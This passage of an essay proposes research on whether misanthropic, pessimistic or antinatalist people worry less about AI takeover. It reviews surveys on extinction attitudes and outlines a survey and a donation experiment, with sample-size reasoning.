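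A tiny fraction of people can be dangerous if they have powerful enough technology. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which the desire to destroy humanity becomes more common. People variously want justice for genocide or environmental damage, an end to suffering, the replacement of humans by a better AI, or the power that killing everyone would give them. The paper presents this as a possible future and gives no data on whether such desires are spreading.

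Someone with a favourable view of extinction can also act on it through ordinary politics. Knutsson suggests influencing which problems policymakers treat as most important, and building skills, networks, organisations and funds. People who favour extinction might prioritise different problems from people who want humanity to survive, but they would have to argue for their priorities in public like anyone else.

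### Whether pessimists worry less about AI

If people with a low opinion of humanity cared less about an AI takeover, they might oppose regulation or ignore the problem. There are far more of them than of people who turn to violence, so this could matter more. But a brief search found no study that compares misanthropy, pessimism or antinatalism with attitudes to AI.

Existing surveys of opinion about AI mostly do not measure whether people want humanity to go extinct. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9 per cent of participants in a 2023 survey agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 72.4 per cent agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world today. Somebody who hoped for extinction could also agree that it was likely. The researchers also asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race,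 but a person who answers "not at all concerned" may think that AI could never do this or may not mind if it does.

Schubert and colleagues found that pessimists tended to judge extinction less bad, which gives some reason to suspect complacency. But judging extinction less bad may not lead people to oppose efforts to prevent it. Coleman and colleagues persuaded some participants that even a fairly small risk of extinction was enough to make preventing it society's top priority. Those participants still gave it no more weight against healthcare or education than a control group did. People's political priorities may not depend much on the beliefs that seem to support them.

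A low opinion of humanity could also make people more worried about AI. Someone who thinks people are greedy and careless has good reason to distrust the companies that build AI systems, and might want strict laws to restrain them. This effect could cancel out any complacency, so a survey that measured only support for regulation might show no difference even if both effects were present.

A better study would measure the steps separately. It could use the Short Antinatalism Scale and measures of misanthropy, general optimism and the weight people give to suffering. Participants would then rate how likely an AI takeover is, how bad extinction would be, and how bad it would be if humans survived without power. They would also say whether they supported particular policies, such as compulsory safety tests. Questions about drug safety or nuclear power would help separate attitudes to AI from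 attitudes to regulation in general. The study should also measure depression, because it might lead people both to agree with antinatalist statements and to lose interest in politics.

A survey of about 800 people would usually detect a correlation as weak as 0.1. Studying people who think extinction would be good would take a much larger sample. If they make up 7 per cent of the population, a survey of 1,000 people would include about 70 of them, and any estimate of the share who supported a law would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With 10,000 people, the margin would fall to about 4 points. Researchers could also recruit from antinatalist forums, though people who post there may differ from those who hold the same views quietly.

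The researchers would need an experiment to find out whether pessimism causes complacency. They could randomly assign people to read an antinatalist argument, a description of factory farming, or something unrelated, and then give everyone a small sum to keep or donate to AI safety research. A donation would be a better test than another survey question because it would cost the participants money.
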